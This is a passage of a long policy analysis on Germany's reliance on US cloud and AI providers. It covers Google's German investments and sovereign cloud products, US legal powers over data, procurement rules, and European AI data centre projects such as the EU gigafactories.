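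The order depended on the user's nationality, so moving Fable to a server in Frankfurt would not have kept it available in Germany. Google is also an American company, so a similar order could cover Gemini, and a data centre in Dietzenbach would not protect its German customers. There is no public sign that the US government has considered such an order.

### An earlier dispute about a prosecutor's email

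In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The news agency AP later reported that the sanctions had led Microsoft to block the email account of Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court. But heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* also quotes a Microsoft spokesperson on "the process that led to excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services". Both statements can be true if the court kept its services and only the official lost his account. Smith would not say how that happened, and the court declined to comment, so it is unclear whether Microsoft or the court switched the account off.

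The case is weaker evidence than the Anthropic order because its main fact is in dispute. But it shows that the problem isn't limited to the newest AI. Email is about the easiest digital service to replace, yet the loss of one account led German politicians to call for more digital sovereignty.

### How a customer becomes dependent

Most customers will never be the target of sanctions. They become dependent because leaving a supplier gets more expensive the longer they stay.

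Suppose a Berlin start-up sells software that reads shipping documents for haulage companies. The founders run Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform and spend months writing instructions that make it read messy delivery notes correctly. To search old documents, the software uses another Google model that turns each page into a list of numbers, so that pages with similar content get similar lists. After three years the start-up pays Google €200,000 a year, and one of Google's competitors offers an equally good service for €160,000.

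The founders would save €40,000 a year, but first they have to pay for the move. These costs are invented, but the tasks are typical:

| Task | One-off cost |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the code that calls Google's services | €60,000 |
| Adapt the instructions to the new model and test them | €40,000 |
| Move the documents and recalculate the lists of numbers | €20,000 |
| Pay both suppliers for three months | €40,000 |
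| Total | €160,000 |

The founders would need four years to earn this back. If they plan just two years ahead, they will leave only if switching saves them at least €80,000 a year. Google could therefore raise its price by another 20%, to €240,000, without losing them, even though it would then charge 50% more than its competitor. This is how switching costs lead to the price rises that critics fear.

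The second and third tasks are specific to AI. A different model responds differently to the same instructions, so the start-up has to test thousands of documents again. It also can't reuse its lists of numbers, because lists from one company's model can't be compared with lists from another's. If the start-up had paid to train its own version of Gemini, it would have to leave that behind too and train another model.

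The start-up could make the move cheaper by planning for it. If it had kept all its calls to Gemini in one small part of its code, the first item in the table might cost €10,000 instead of €60,000. Vertex AI also offers models from other companies, so the founders could replace Gemini without moving their data, but they would still be Google Cloud customers. From January 2027 the EU's Data Act will stop cloud providers from charging customers for switching. That will help firms with very large amounts of data, but the costs in the table don't include a transfer fee.

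The Anthropic order forced some companies to make such a change within hours. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises them to look for every internal tool that might call the withdrawn models, including tools that automatically choose the newest version. It also warns them to check their customer contracts, data rules and industry regulations before they use a substitute. A bank, for example, may have to validate a new model before relying on it, even if the programming takes only an afternoon.

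Estimates of the total cost to Europe of moving away from US technology differ widely. *Big Tech Funded a €115 Billion Warning Against Europe's Digital Independence* (Rudra, 2026) describes a study that Amazon, Google and Meta funded through their lobby group, CCIA Europe. The study put the cost at €115 billion, more than six times the Commission's estimate of €18 billion. The companies have an interest in a high figure because it makes leaving them look unaffordable. But a high cost of leaving also supports critics who say Europe is too dependent on them.

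### Who is worried, and who isn't?

Hardly anyone in the German debate opposed Google's investment. Even Katharina Hölzle, a director at the Fraunhofer Institute in Stuttgart and the critic with the clearest argument, welcomed it as a sign that Germany is "more attractive than we think". But she told Kaufmann she was concerned that the new infrastructure "will make it even harder for us to disengage later on". She also said it was crucial to watch where the data are stored and who has access to them. The start-up example supports her first point, because leaving gets harder with each additional customer and year.

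Wolfgang Eppler, who studies the effects of technology at a research institute in Karlsruhe, warned against becoming "too dependent" on a US company that will store and process German data. He also called the €5.5 billion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the $500 billion that Americans are investing at home. The two criticisms are compatible because the programme is small only by American standards. In Germany, it could account for about a ninth of yearly investment in data centres.

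Barbara Engels of the IW, who defines sovereignty as the capacity to act, told AFP that "we must use this infrastructure while developing our own capabilities", according to The Local. This is sensible as long as Germany does develop its own capabilities. Companies can start using Google's infrastructure straight away, while a European alternative takes years to build and has to win customers who are already established with other providers.

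Bitkom calls the investment a "big win" because, it argues, Germany has too little computing capacity. The association says that the United States adds more each year than Germany has in total, and that only a thousandth of the proposed 2026 federal budget was for AI. If so, turning Google away would leave German firms with less capacity and no substitute. Bitkom represents American companies as well as German ones, so it was likely to welcome the investment, but its argument about capacity doesn't depend on who its members are.

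Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, thinks Europe should use data from its industrial companies to train smaller models for specific tasks, where he says "the race is still wide open", instead of competing in the most advanced models. A machinery manufacturer with its own good small model would be less exposed to an order like the one in June, but it would still need a large model for much of its other work, such as programming.

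At the centre's opening, Wildberger answered such fears by proposing to combine "equal partnerships" with more development "under our own steam", as Dawn's *Google opens AI centre as Berlin defends reliance on US tech* (2026) translates him. The June order raises doubts about equal partnerships, because Washington acted without European consent and the Commission was still assessing the consequences two days later. Google may well treat Germany as an equal partner, but it can't promise that the US government will do the same.

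### The July 2026 paper

Sinemus had welcomed Google's investment in Hesse eight months before the paper came out, and the paper doesn't reject American suppliers either.

Köhler-Geib and colleagues list several dozen measures and rate most of them from 1 to 5, both for feasibility and for how much they would help digital sovereignty. They want the Commission to negotiate a framework contract with the leading European cloud providers that every public body in the EU could order from. They rate this 3 for feasibility and 5 for effect.

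They also propose a similar contract with two or three American cloud providers, and rate its effect almost as high, at 4. The three don't explain this rating, which seems odd for a plan to make Europe more sovereign by buying from American firms. But a contract for all of Europe's public bodies would presumably give the EU more bargaining power than a single town has when it negotiates with Google, so the EU could insist on security requirements and better terms for leaving. This would help with prices and perhaps with switching costs, though no contract would have stopped the order of 12 June.

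For AI, they suggest that several countries found a joint company to build a large European language model, as France and Germany did with Airbus for aircraft. Airbus is an encouraging example of what Europe can do, but it took a long time to succeed. By their account, the consortium dates from 1970 and was established in world markets by the 1990s at the latest. European companies are choosing their AI suppliers now, and in twenty years most of them will have built a great deal on those suppliers' technology.

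### What the Berlin centre adds

The centre adds nothing to Europe's reliance on American chips and almost nothing to its reliance on American data centres, since Google has not mentioned any computing infrastructure there. It can affect Europe's reliance on the US for AI models, software and skilled people.

The centre most clearly adds to reliance among founders and developers. Three of the four known events in the building between March and June 2026 dealt mainly with Google's own products. A founder who spends a day learning to build with Gemini is more likely to choose it, and switching to another supplier gets harder from then on. Start-ups are especially worth winning because they haven't yet settled on a supplier and some will become large customers.

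But the centre can't reach many people. If Google held 200 events a year and filled its 80-seat room every time, it would get 16,000 visits, many of them from people who come more than once or already use Gemini. Google also offers the same tools and much of the same training online, with no limit on places. The centre probably changes which supplier dozens or hundreds of young companies choose each year, which matters to Google's sales team but has little effect on a market worth more than €60 billion.

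The research partnerships could increase reliance on Google in some ways and reduce it in others. Cloud credits tie scientists to the company, but Rückert's tests could help hospitals compare Google's medical AI with a European competitor's, which would put them in a better position to switch.

The effect on skilled people is also small, because Google has announced no new research posts for the centre. If the research floor persuades a scientist to stay in Berlin instead of moving to California, Germany gains because it keeps the person and their taxes, although Google still gets the work. Germany loses if the scientist would otherwise have joined a German company or university.

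Critics could also point out that the centre gives Google a place in the capital to make its case to policymakers against rules that favour European suppliers. There is no evidence so far that this has changed any decision. Companies of Google's size had access to ministers long before the centre opened, as the press conference with Klingbeil showed.

### What the data centres add

The data centres in Hesse have a more direct effect. They give Google capacity to sell for many years and make its cloud acceptable to some customers who would not store their data abroad. A hospital or public authority that has kept its own servers for this reason may now rent from Google.

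They also take up space and electricity that a European provider could have used. A competitor who wants to build near Google's site in Dietzenbach has to look for another plot and perhaps wait years for power. This is a good reason to take Hölzle's warning literally, because a country can cancel a contract much faster than it can replace a data centre.

However, the programme is modest by industry standards, averaging about €340 million a quarter. Even if all of it went into data centres, it would be little more than 3% of the €10 billion that American cloud providers were investing in Europe each quarter in 2025. Europe would therefore be almost exactly as dependent on US technology if Google had never come to Dietzenbach.

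### Would firms use Google from abroad anyway?

Defenders of the investment argue that German firms will use American cloud services wherever the servers are, so it is better to have them in Hesse, where they at least bring some jobs and taxes. This argument is convincing when applied to existing customers, because most of them would stay with Google without the new buildings and use one of its other data centres in Europe.

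Whether Google's new customers add to reliance on US technology depends on which provider they would otherwise have chosen. Suppose Google has about a tenth of the European market and these customers would have chosen among the other providers in proportion to market share. European providers have 15% of the whole market, or one-sixth of the market excluding Google. About one in six customers that Google wins through its new data centres would therefore have gone to a European provider. Most of the others would have gone to Amazon or Microsoft, so choosing Google does not make them more reliant on US technology.

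The true share could be higher. Customers who choose Google because it has servers in Germany care where their data is stored, so they are probably more likely than average to consider a German provider. A data centre in Hesse removes one of their best reasons to buy from Telekom or another European firm, and the argument that they would have used Google from abroad doesn't apply to them.

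## Can Google's sovereign cloud products answer the fear?

Google's sovereign cloud products can answer part of the fear. Google sells German customers three products that limit, to different degrees, who can reach their data or switch off their service. The strictest ones protect data well and would keep running for some time if the US government ordered Google to stop service. But all three run on Google's software, so they do little to prevent price rises or keep profits from flowing to the United States.

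Marianne Janik said at the November 2025 press conference that customers could choose "how much digital sovereignty they want", heise reported. The next day, Google Cloud (2025) opened a "Sovereign Cloud Hub" in Munich to advise them. In its announcement, Google calls the first two products Google Cloud Data Boundary and Google Cloud Dedicated. The third is Google Cloud Air-Gapped, also known as the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud. The names change often. Google still calls the first product "Assured Workloads" in *Regulatorische Hürden und Wirtschaftliche Rahmenbedingungen*, a letter in the register of lobbyists.

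### Data Boundary: Google's machines, someone else's keys

Data Boundary is the weakest of the three. It runs on Google's own machines, which Google's staff operate and update. According to the letter, Google keeps German customers' data in Frankfurt, provides support from within the EU and lets customers manage their encryption keys outside Google.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a long random number, can read it. Cloud providers usually encrypt the data they store but also hold the keys. This protects the data if someone steals a disk, but not if an authority can order the provider to decrypt it. With external keys, the customer or a partner holds the key on a separate system. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management*, the customer can approve or deny each request for the key based on the reason given.

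Suppose a hospital wants to count how many of its patients had a certain side effect:

1. Its program asks for the records. Google has stored them encrypted with a data key, which is itself encrypted with the hospital's outside key.
2. Google's system sends the encrypted data key to the hospital's key manager.
3. The key manager approves the request, unlocks the data key and sends it back.
4. Google's machine decrypts the records into its working memory, and the processor counts.
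5. The machine encrypts whatever it stores again.

In step 4 the records are readable on a machine that Google controls, because a processor normally can't work on encrypted data. There are ways to compute on data while it stays encrypted, but they are far too slow for most purposes. So Google could in principle copy the records from memory if someone ordered it to. External keys therefore give much better protection to an archive that nobody opens than to a database in constant use.

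Confidential computing makes such copying much harder. The processor encrypts the working memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data. The chip can also send the hospital a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and the key manager can refuse step 3 unless the fingerprint matches a program the hospital trusts. The hospital still has to trust the chipmaker, usually AMD, Intel or Nvidia, all American companies. Researchers have bypassed these protections several times, although most of the attacks are difficult.

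None of this helps if Google has to stop the service. The hospital would still have its keys, but the data and the programs would be on machines it could no longer use. It would need a recent copy somewhere else.

Google and STACKIT, the cloud of the Schwarz Group, offer such a copy for Google's office software, Workspace. The user's own device encrypts the documents before they reach Google, and STACKIT keeps backups in its European data centres. Google's *Informationen zu VergabeBeschG, Cybersicherheit, Sovereign Cloud, AI-Mode*, another letter in the lobby register, promises that customers could open these files with other programs in an emergency. The encryption makes Workspace less convenient, because Google's servers can't search or summarise text they can't read.

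### Dedicated: Google's software in a Thales cloud

With Dedicated, another company owns and runs the machines. In its letter, Google describes the German version as an "isolated universe" in Berlin, and Google Cloud says it is physically and logically separate from its global cloud. In May 2026 the French defence group Thales agreed to set up a German company to run it. Thales will fully own and control the infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Thales inks deal with Google for homegrown German cloud provider* (2026). The service was in preview at the time, with a general launch planned for the end of 2026.

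The trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026) reported that the Thales company will also control the keys. The company's staff will be in Germany, and Thales (2026) promises that no third party will be able to access the data. But Google still writes the software. Thales presumably checks each update before installing it and might catch anything suspicious, though few companies could examine all the code of a modern cloud.

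If Google had to stop, the machines would keep running because they belong to Thales, but they would no longer get Google's security fixes. Neither company has said how long Thales could run the service safely without them. Thales plans to let customers keep backups in its French cloud, PREMI3NS. That would help after a fire in Berlin, but the French cloud also runs on Google's software and would miss the same updates.

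PREMI3NS is also the best evidence that the arrangement can satisfy a strict regulator. It has passed SecNumCloud 3.2, a French government security standard that includes rules against foreign control. The German service is at an earlier stage, and Thales is designing it to meet Germany's C5 security catalogue and the new C3A criteria for sovereign clouds.

### Air-Gapped: no connection to Google at all

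An air-gapped system has no connection to the internet or to Google. Google supplies the software, and the customer installs the system in its own building or pays a partner to host it. Deutsche Telekom's IT subsidiary T-Systems, which has sold sovereign cloud services with Google since 2021, offers this hosting, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Ultra-secure air-gapped Google Cloud hosted by T-Systems*. The customer or the partner runs the machines and can hold all the encryption keys.

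Google told its correspondent that the air-gapped system "basically" manages without updates. The German blog post *Vertrauen ist kein Update* (2026) objects that the updates still come from Google, so the dependence remains. Both can be right. The system doesn't need Google to run day to day, but its operator will want repairs and new functions, which somebody has to carry in by hand. Skipping updates is less risky on an air-gapped system than on a machine connected to the internet, but it is still risky. The Stuxnet virus reached an Iranian nuclear plant without an internet connection, probably on a USB stick. In its letter, Google praises automatic updates as a "digital immune system" for its cloud customers, but air-gapped customers have to do without them.

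If Google had to stop supporting an air-gapped customer, the customer would notice no change on the first day, but problems would build up over months or years as flaws went unrepaired and spare parts ran out. Google also offers Gemini for these systems. An installed copy would keep working after an order like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026, though it would gradually fall behind newer models.

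### What can US authorities demand?

Microsoft spent years fighting an American warrant for emails it stored in Ireland, until the CLOUD Act of 2018 ended the dispute in the government's favour. The act requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data that it possesses or controls, wherever the server is. Investigators generally need a judge's order to get the contents of messages and files, so the act doesn't let them search a data centre in Frankfurt at will.

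The German interior ministry requested an expert opinion on these powers. Universität zu Köln's *Rechtsgutachten zur US-Rechtslage* is dated March 2025 and became public in redacted form that December after a freedom of information request, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch. Its main conclusion is that who controls the data matters more than where it is stored. American courts interpret control broadly, and it is enough that a senior employee can have the data sent over. A parent company normally has such control over its German subsidiary, and a court can punish the parent for refusing to use it.

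This weakens an assurance that Kristina Sinemus gave when Google announced its investment. She said contracts could ensure that data was used only in Germany and Europe, but such contracts bind Google, not American courts.

American intelligence agencies have two other ways to get data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them demand data about foreigners abroad from US providers. A secret court approves the rules once a year but doesn't examine each target. Under Executive Order 12333, the agencies can also collect data abroad without asking the provider, by exploiting security holes. No choice of supplier rules this out. A badly secured German cloud may be easier to break into than a well-secured American one, so Google has a point when it argues that there is no sovereignty without security.

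Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, a foreign court's order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad. The order must normally be based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Google could therefore receive an American order to hand over a German patient's file and face a European fine for obeying it. The Cologne opinion adds that European companies can't use the objection procedure in the CLOUD Act, because the EU and the United States don't have the agreement it requires.

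The same conflict ended Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transatlantic data transfers. The European Court of Justice struck it down in 2020, partly because Europeans had too little legal protection against US surveillance. Its successor survived a challenge in the EU's General Court in September 2025. Storing data in Frankfurt avoids routine transfers to the US, but the US government could still demand the data later.

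### Can a provider lock itself out?

The interior ministry also asked the Cologne expert about this, and the answer matters for all three products. If Google stores only encrypted data and someone else has the key, the duty to hand over readable data probably doesn't apply. But under American law, companies are also expected to preserve evidence they may need in court. A provider that often receives demands for data and deliberately makes itself unable to answer them could face fines or criminal penalties. The expert doubts that a provider can escape its duties this way.

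Data Boundary is the most exposed, because Google runs the machines and, without confidential computing, the data is readable on them during processing. Google is in a better position with an air-gapped system, because it never had the data and so has nothing to preserve.

Dedicated is in between. Critics often object that a German subsidiary is just the American company with a new label. Markus Beckedahl, a digital rights campaigner, made this point in *Souveränitäswashing erreicht die Bundesregierung* (2026) after Karsten Wildberger said on television that US providers now build sovereign services from which no data leaks. Beckedahl was writing about Amazon and Microsoft, and noted that a Microsoft representative in France had been unable to guarantee under oath that no data would go to US authorities. His objection is convincing for subsidiaries, but it doesn't apply directly to the Thales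 company, which Google won't own.

Still, a European owner does not guarantee protection. According to the Universität zu Köln opinion, American courts can claim jurisdiction over a foreign company that does enough business in the United States. An American branch of the parent company may be enough for general jurisdiction, though a subsidiary is not, and selling a cloud service to Americans can be enough in a case about that service. Thales does business in the United States. A separate German company that sells only to German customers would be much harder to reach, so the protection depends a lot on how Thales sets up the business.

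In a statement reproduced in *Data sovereignty with cloud software*, BITMi, the association of mid-sized German IT companies, concluded from the opinion that companies based, managed and owned in Europe are the safest choice. BITMi's members compete with Google, but the opinion largely supports this conclusion on the CLOUD Act.

### What the armed forces bought

BWI, the federally owned company that runs IT for the German armed forces (Bundeswehr), chose the air-gapped version. It signed a framework agreement with a German Google subsidiary for two physically separate systems, one for open and one for protected data, according to heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud*. Both will be in the Bundeswehr's own data centres. Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr* gives the end of 2027 as the target for starting operations.

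The Green politician Konstantin von Notz pointed to the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, whose Microsoft email account reportedly stopped working after US sanctions. He warned that the same could happen to the Bundeswehr, where the consequences could be far worse. Arne Schönbohm, a former head of the federal IT security agency, called the Google cloud "the wrong way to go" and said Germany should use the expertise of companies such as SAP and the Schwarz Group. heise online's *Dependencies in the Bundeswehr* reported that Google and BWI rejected the concerns. Google says the Bundeswehr "has control over its data at all times".

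Von Notz's comparison doesn't quite fit. Microsoft could act on an email account because it ran the service, whereas Google will have no connection to the Bundeswehr's machines, so it can't switch them off from outside. Schönbohm's objection is harder to answer, because money that goes to Google doesn't help a German supplier develop something comparable.

Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, who chairs the European Parliament's defence committee, saw very little security risk. osna.fm's *German Military's Google Deal Faces Political Backlash* reports her argument that the data will be outside US jurisdiction because it will be in Germany, in data centres run by BWI. She is probably right that it will be outside US jurisdiction, but the reason is that BWI runs the machines and Google can't reach them. If the same data were in a Google data centre in Hanau, it would also be in Germany, but a US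 court could still order Google to produce it.

### The intelligence services follow

*Deutsche Geheimdienste setzen auf Cloud-System von Google* (Flade and Pinkert, 2026) reported in October 2026 for the broadcasters NDR and WDR that Germany's three federal intelligence services want a shared cloud, with Google in a major role. It would also be air-gapped. The services would use it to exchange information classified up to "secret", and insiders expect it to cost at least €500 million, according to *Vertrauen ist kein Update*. The launch, planned for early 2027, has already slipped.

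EconoTimes' *Germany's Intelligence Agencies Plan Google Cloud for Classified Files* (2026) reports that the domestic intelligence service told the broadcasters it still prioritises European products but needs modern technology. Friedrich Merz defended the plan at the government's digital summit on 2 November by saying he had great trust in the intelligence services. That was an odd answer to critics who were asking what happens when the system needs updates and Google isn't allowed to deliver them, since hardly any of them doubted the services' honesty.

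In *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026), Beckedahl also attacked the government's wider reasoning. As he describes it, the government believes that if American companies build enough data centres in Germany, the two countries will be too closely linked for Washington to do any harm. The June order is some evidence against this, since American cloud companies already had billions invested in Europe.

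### Google's fight over procurement

The German state buys a lot of IT, so its purchasing rules matter to Google. In August 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to speed up public procurement. It included a clause, in section 128 of the competition act, that would let authorities set conditions about "security of supply or digital sovereignty" when they award a contract.

Google supported the bill but opposed the clause. In its letters, it complained that the cabinet had added the clause after the public consultation. It said the criteria in the explanatory notes seemed tailored to a very small range of products and would create legal uncertainty, add bureaucracy and cement the state's existing dependence instead of reducing it. Google asked for a definition of digital sovereignty that was neutral between technologies and open to competition. In the shorter letter, Google uses the informal *Du*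 to address the recipient, who sits on the advisory council of the federal network regulator.

Google doesn't name the supplier it has in mind, but it is probably Microsoft. The longer letter cites a US government review board's report on a break-in at Microsoft to show the danger of depending on a single provider. It also complains that certain official cloud requirements were "still not available" to all other providers. This may refer to Delos, an SAP subsidiary that offers Microsoft's cloud to German authorities and worked early on with the federal IT security agency on such requirements.

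If so, Google's argument deserves to be taken seriously. A rule that only one established product can meet would protect that product, wherever it came from. A second American supplier would give authorities more bargaining power over prices and an alternative if Microsoft had a serious security failure. But it wouldn't protect them against an order from Washington, because such an order could bind both companies. To address that risk, the criteria have to cover who can stop the service, and Google's ordinary cloud will do badly on that criterion under any honest definition.

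In its September 2025 submission on data centres, Google warned that an exclusionary "Buy European" approach could hold back innovation and growth, and recommended partnerships and a choice of clouds. Its deals with Thales, T-Systems and STACKIT fit that recommendation, and Google earns money from such partnerships.

The opposing side wanted stricter rules. A Bundestag paper of April 2026 proposed that authorities prioritise open standards and open-source software. This would deal with the update problem directly, because another company could take over the maintenance if the first one had to stop. But the authorities would have more to do, since somebody has to pay for that maintenance and do it well.

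Google did not get its way. The Bundestag passed the act on 23 April 2026, the Bundesrat agreed on 8 May, and it took effect on 1 July, according to Dieckert's *Vergabebeschleunigungsgesetz tritt am 01.07.2026 in Kraft*. *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Bareiß, Wiehle and colleagues, 2026) records that shortly before the vote, the economic committee had even strengthened digital sovereignty and cybersecurity in the rules on exemptions from procurement law and on choosing the winning bid.

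Supporters of strict rules also got less than they wanted. The law firm Sonntag & Partner's *Sonderinformation Vergabebeschleunigungsgesetz beschlossen* (2026) explains that authorities may now give digital sovereignty more weight when they buy IT, software and cloud services, but don't have to. Less than four months after the act took effect, the intelligence services' plan to use Google's technology became public.

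### Which fears does each product meet?

| Fear | Data Boundary | Dedicated | Air-Gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| US authorities obtain the data | Partly met, best with outside keys and confidential computing | Largely met, if Thales keeps the German company separate | Almost entirely met, apart from espionage |
| Washington orders the service to stop | Not met | Met for a time, until missing updates become a risk | Met for longer, with the same limit |
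| Google raises its prices | Not met | Hardly met | Hardly met |
| Profits go to the United States | Not met | Partly met, since Thales earns a share | Partly met if a European partner runs it |

Google makes it cheaper to move data out of its cloud. It says it was the first large cloud provider to abolish fees for customers who leave, and it offers a free service for transferring data between clouds, although the EU's Data Act would let it charge customers what the transfers cost. But a customer who leaves still has to rewrite and test software built for Google's services, whether it ran in Frankfurt, at Thales or at the Bundeswehr.

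The products that protect customers best also have little to do with the data centres Google is building. An air-gapped system is in the customer's or a partner's building, and the German Dedicated cloud has its own infrastructure in Berlin. Hanau and Dietzenbach will mostly provide capacity for Google's ordinary cloud and presumably for Data Boundary, which would stop working if Google had to stop providing it.

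## What AI capacity are Germany and the EU building themselves?

Deutsche Telekom opened an AI data centre in Munich in February 2026 and had sold all its capacity by November. The Schwarz Group is putting €11 billion into a larger one in Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin. The EU wants up to seven AI gigafactories for about €30 billion, but it has not yet chosen who will build them, and most of the public money depends on a budget that only starts in 2028.

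These projects would put much more computing power under European control. But most of the AI chips will still come from the United States, and the projects together cost less than the largest American technology firms spend in a month.

### Telekom and Nvidia in Munich

Telekom and Nvidia presented the Munich data centre a week before Google announced its investment programme. Deutsche Telekom called the project "a one-billion-euro partnership" and said German companies would use it to develop AI with their own data. According to heise online's *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half*, the centre is also powerful enough to train large language models, in particular a European one called Soofi. Germany had very little AI computing power before, if 10,000 chips could raise it by half.

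According to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*, Ferri Abolhassan, head of Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems, told reporters in November 2026 that the site was sold out. Its customers include Siemens, Daimler Truck and the Munich company Agile Robots. Abolhassan said Daimler Truck could now test new vehicle functions in less than a day instead of seven.

Telekom is therefore doubling the number of Nvidia chips from 10,000 to 20,000, according to osna.fm's *Telekom Doubles AI Server Power in Munich*. This will raise the site's power to 20 megawatts, less than a third of what the first Google building in Dietzenbach could need.

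The first stage cost about €1 billion, or €100,000 per chip, while the expansion will cost just under €250 million, or €25,000 per chip. The building already exists, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. The first figure may also include software and services, or a partner may be paying for some of the new chips.

### Schwarz in Lübbenau

The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, runs its own cloud, STACKIT, through its subsidiary Schwarz Digits. The Local puts the cost of its new data centre in Lübbenau at €11 billion, twice as much as Google's whole German programme. According to Kuhn and Vargas, the site was still planned or under construction at the end of October 2026, with a grid connection of more than 100 megawatts. They gave it 2.2, the best score in their rating, and praised the top two projects for showing that closed cooling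 circuits, on-site storage and regional green electricity are feasible. Another Schwarz site, in Dummerstorf near Rostock, came fourth.

Unlike a start-up cloud provider, Schwarz can presumably use part of the data centre itself while it looks for outside customers, because its thousands of shops need computing power for their tills, warehouses and ordering systems.

In November 2026 Schwarz Digits and Bull, a French maker of supercomputers, presented plans for a European AI and cloud system that would combine STACKIT with servers built in France. They said Europe could deliver AI "entirely on its own terms", as Stan reported in *Bull and Schwarz Digits plan a sovereign European AI and cloud stack* (2026). This claim is too strong if it includes the chips. No European company makes AI processors that can compete with Nvidia's, so the French servers will probably contain American processors.

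### The EU's seven gigafactories

EuroHPC JU, through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers, opened the tender for the gigafactories on 30 July 2026. Four sites are to have at least 75,000 AI chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). That is at least 600,000 chips in total, thirty times as many as Munich will have after its expansion.

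*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) gives a minimum of 100,000 chips for every site, but Open Future's lower figure for four of the sites fits the official rules better. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires gigafactories to have three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful of Europe's existing "AI factories", the smaller centres attached to its supercomputers.

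The EU and its member states would buy computing time from the gigafactories as an "anchor customer", rather than own them. Developers could then show banks that they have a reliable customer, which would help them borrow the rest of the money they need. The public side is supposed to contribute up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion.

Only about €2 billion of the €30 billion looks fairly safe. Open Future puts the firm EU commitment at around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says most of the public money will come from the next long-term EU budget, which governments still have to agree on. Germany has been comparatively generous. In August it raised its funding for a gigafactory by about €200 million to €1 billion, according to *Bund stockt KI-Gigafactory-Förderung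 auf eine Milliarde Euro auf* (2026).

The timetable has slipped. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December. On 5 November it extended the deadline for one of the tender's two lots again, to 4 February 2027, so that all member states could finish their budget procedures. It originally wanted to pick the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. Even if it chose the winners in March 2027, the first gigafactory might not be running until the autumn of 2028.

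### Does Germany have a bidder?

Germany has two known candidates, and both are in difficulty. Deutsche Telekom would build in Bavaria but has not decided whether to invest. While the November deadline still stood, its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said the bid would not fail for lack of money, according to the company. In November he said Telekom's investors could not finance the project on the current terms.

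Höttges objects that a gigafactory's machines could sit unused. According to Bernhard, he had expected public customers to guarantee 30% to 35% of its use. He now says this applies only to the computing part of the business, which lowers the real figure to 10% to 15%. Yet the operator would have to reserve 60% of its capacity for the public sector.

Suppose a gigafactory costs €100 million a month and can sell 100 units of computing time. It breaks even at €1 million per unit if it sells them all. Under the terms Höttges describes, it reserves 60 units for public customers, who might buy only 10 to 15. Even if private customers buy the other 40, it sells just 50 to 55 units and must charge about €1.8 million to €2 million per unit to break even. An American provider with fully booked data centres could easily charge less.

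This is the worst case, since public bodies may buy more than they guarantee. Höttges was also bargaining in public for better terms. But the problem would disappear only if the tender documents were very different from his description.

The other candidate is a consortium led by the construction company Hochtief. The telecoms company Vodafone and the cloud provider Ionos have left it, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026). Hochtief can build the data centres, but it needs partners who can sell computing time, as Ionos does.

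EuroHPC JU expects up to seven gigafactories in at least seven countries, so Germany can hardly count on more than one. Telekom and Hochtief would therefore mostly be competing with each other rather than with foreign groups. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes one such foreign group, which includes Nokia and the Swedish telecoms company Telia. If neither German group submits a convincing bid, Germany could end up without a site, even though it has set aside €1 billion.

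Abolhassan said Telekom could get money, land and even electricity, but everyone who offers them asks whether it can find enough customers to use the machines. Google, by contrast, complained to the digital ministry about slow permits and grid connections. Google already has customers all over the world, while a European provider has to find them first. A firm order from the state might solve that problem, but more building land won't.

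### What governments have decided

At the Berlin summit in November 2025, Merz and Macron backed the idea of favouring European suppliers. This could mean giving them extra points in public tenders, reserving some contracts for them, or requiring a share of European parts. A year later, German procurement law still lets each authority decide how much weight to give digital sovereignty.

The Greens, who are in opposition, want to go further. *Souverän gegen Big Tech*, a strategy paper by the co-leader of their parliamentary group (Dröge, 2026), proposes a minimum quota for European-made components in the medium term. This could work for cooling, power supplies and network equipment, where Europe has strong manufacturers. A quota based on value would be much harder to meet, because AI chips usually account for most of an AI data centre's cost.

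Other countries have reasons to oppose a strong preference for European firms. When advisers gave the European Commission a blueprint in late November 2026 for catching up in AI, the Irish government defended American technology, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026). Google and several other American firms have their European headquarters in Dublin.

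Council Regulation 2026/150 has already given EuroHPC JU the power to set up gigafactories. But the broader law on cloud computing and AI, which the Commission proposed in June 2026, still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Approval usually takes more than a year for a law of this size, so the law will probably come too late to affect the first gigafactory contracts.

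Germany's data centre strategy mainly aims to at least double the country's total capacity by 2030 and quadruple its capacity for AI. Quadrupling in four years means growing by about 41% a year, or 32% if the government counts from 2025. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure recently grew by 43% a year. The two rates measure different things, but they suggest that Germany would find it hard to keep its current position, let alone catch up.

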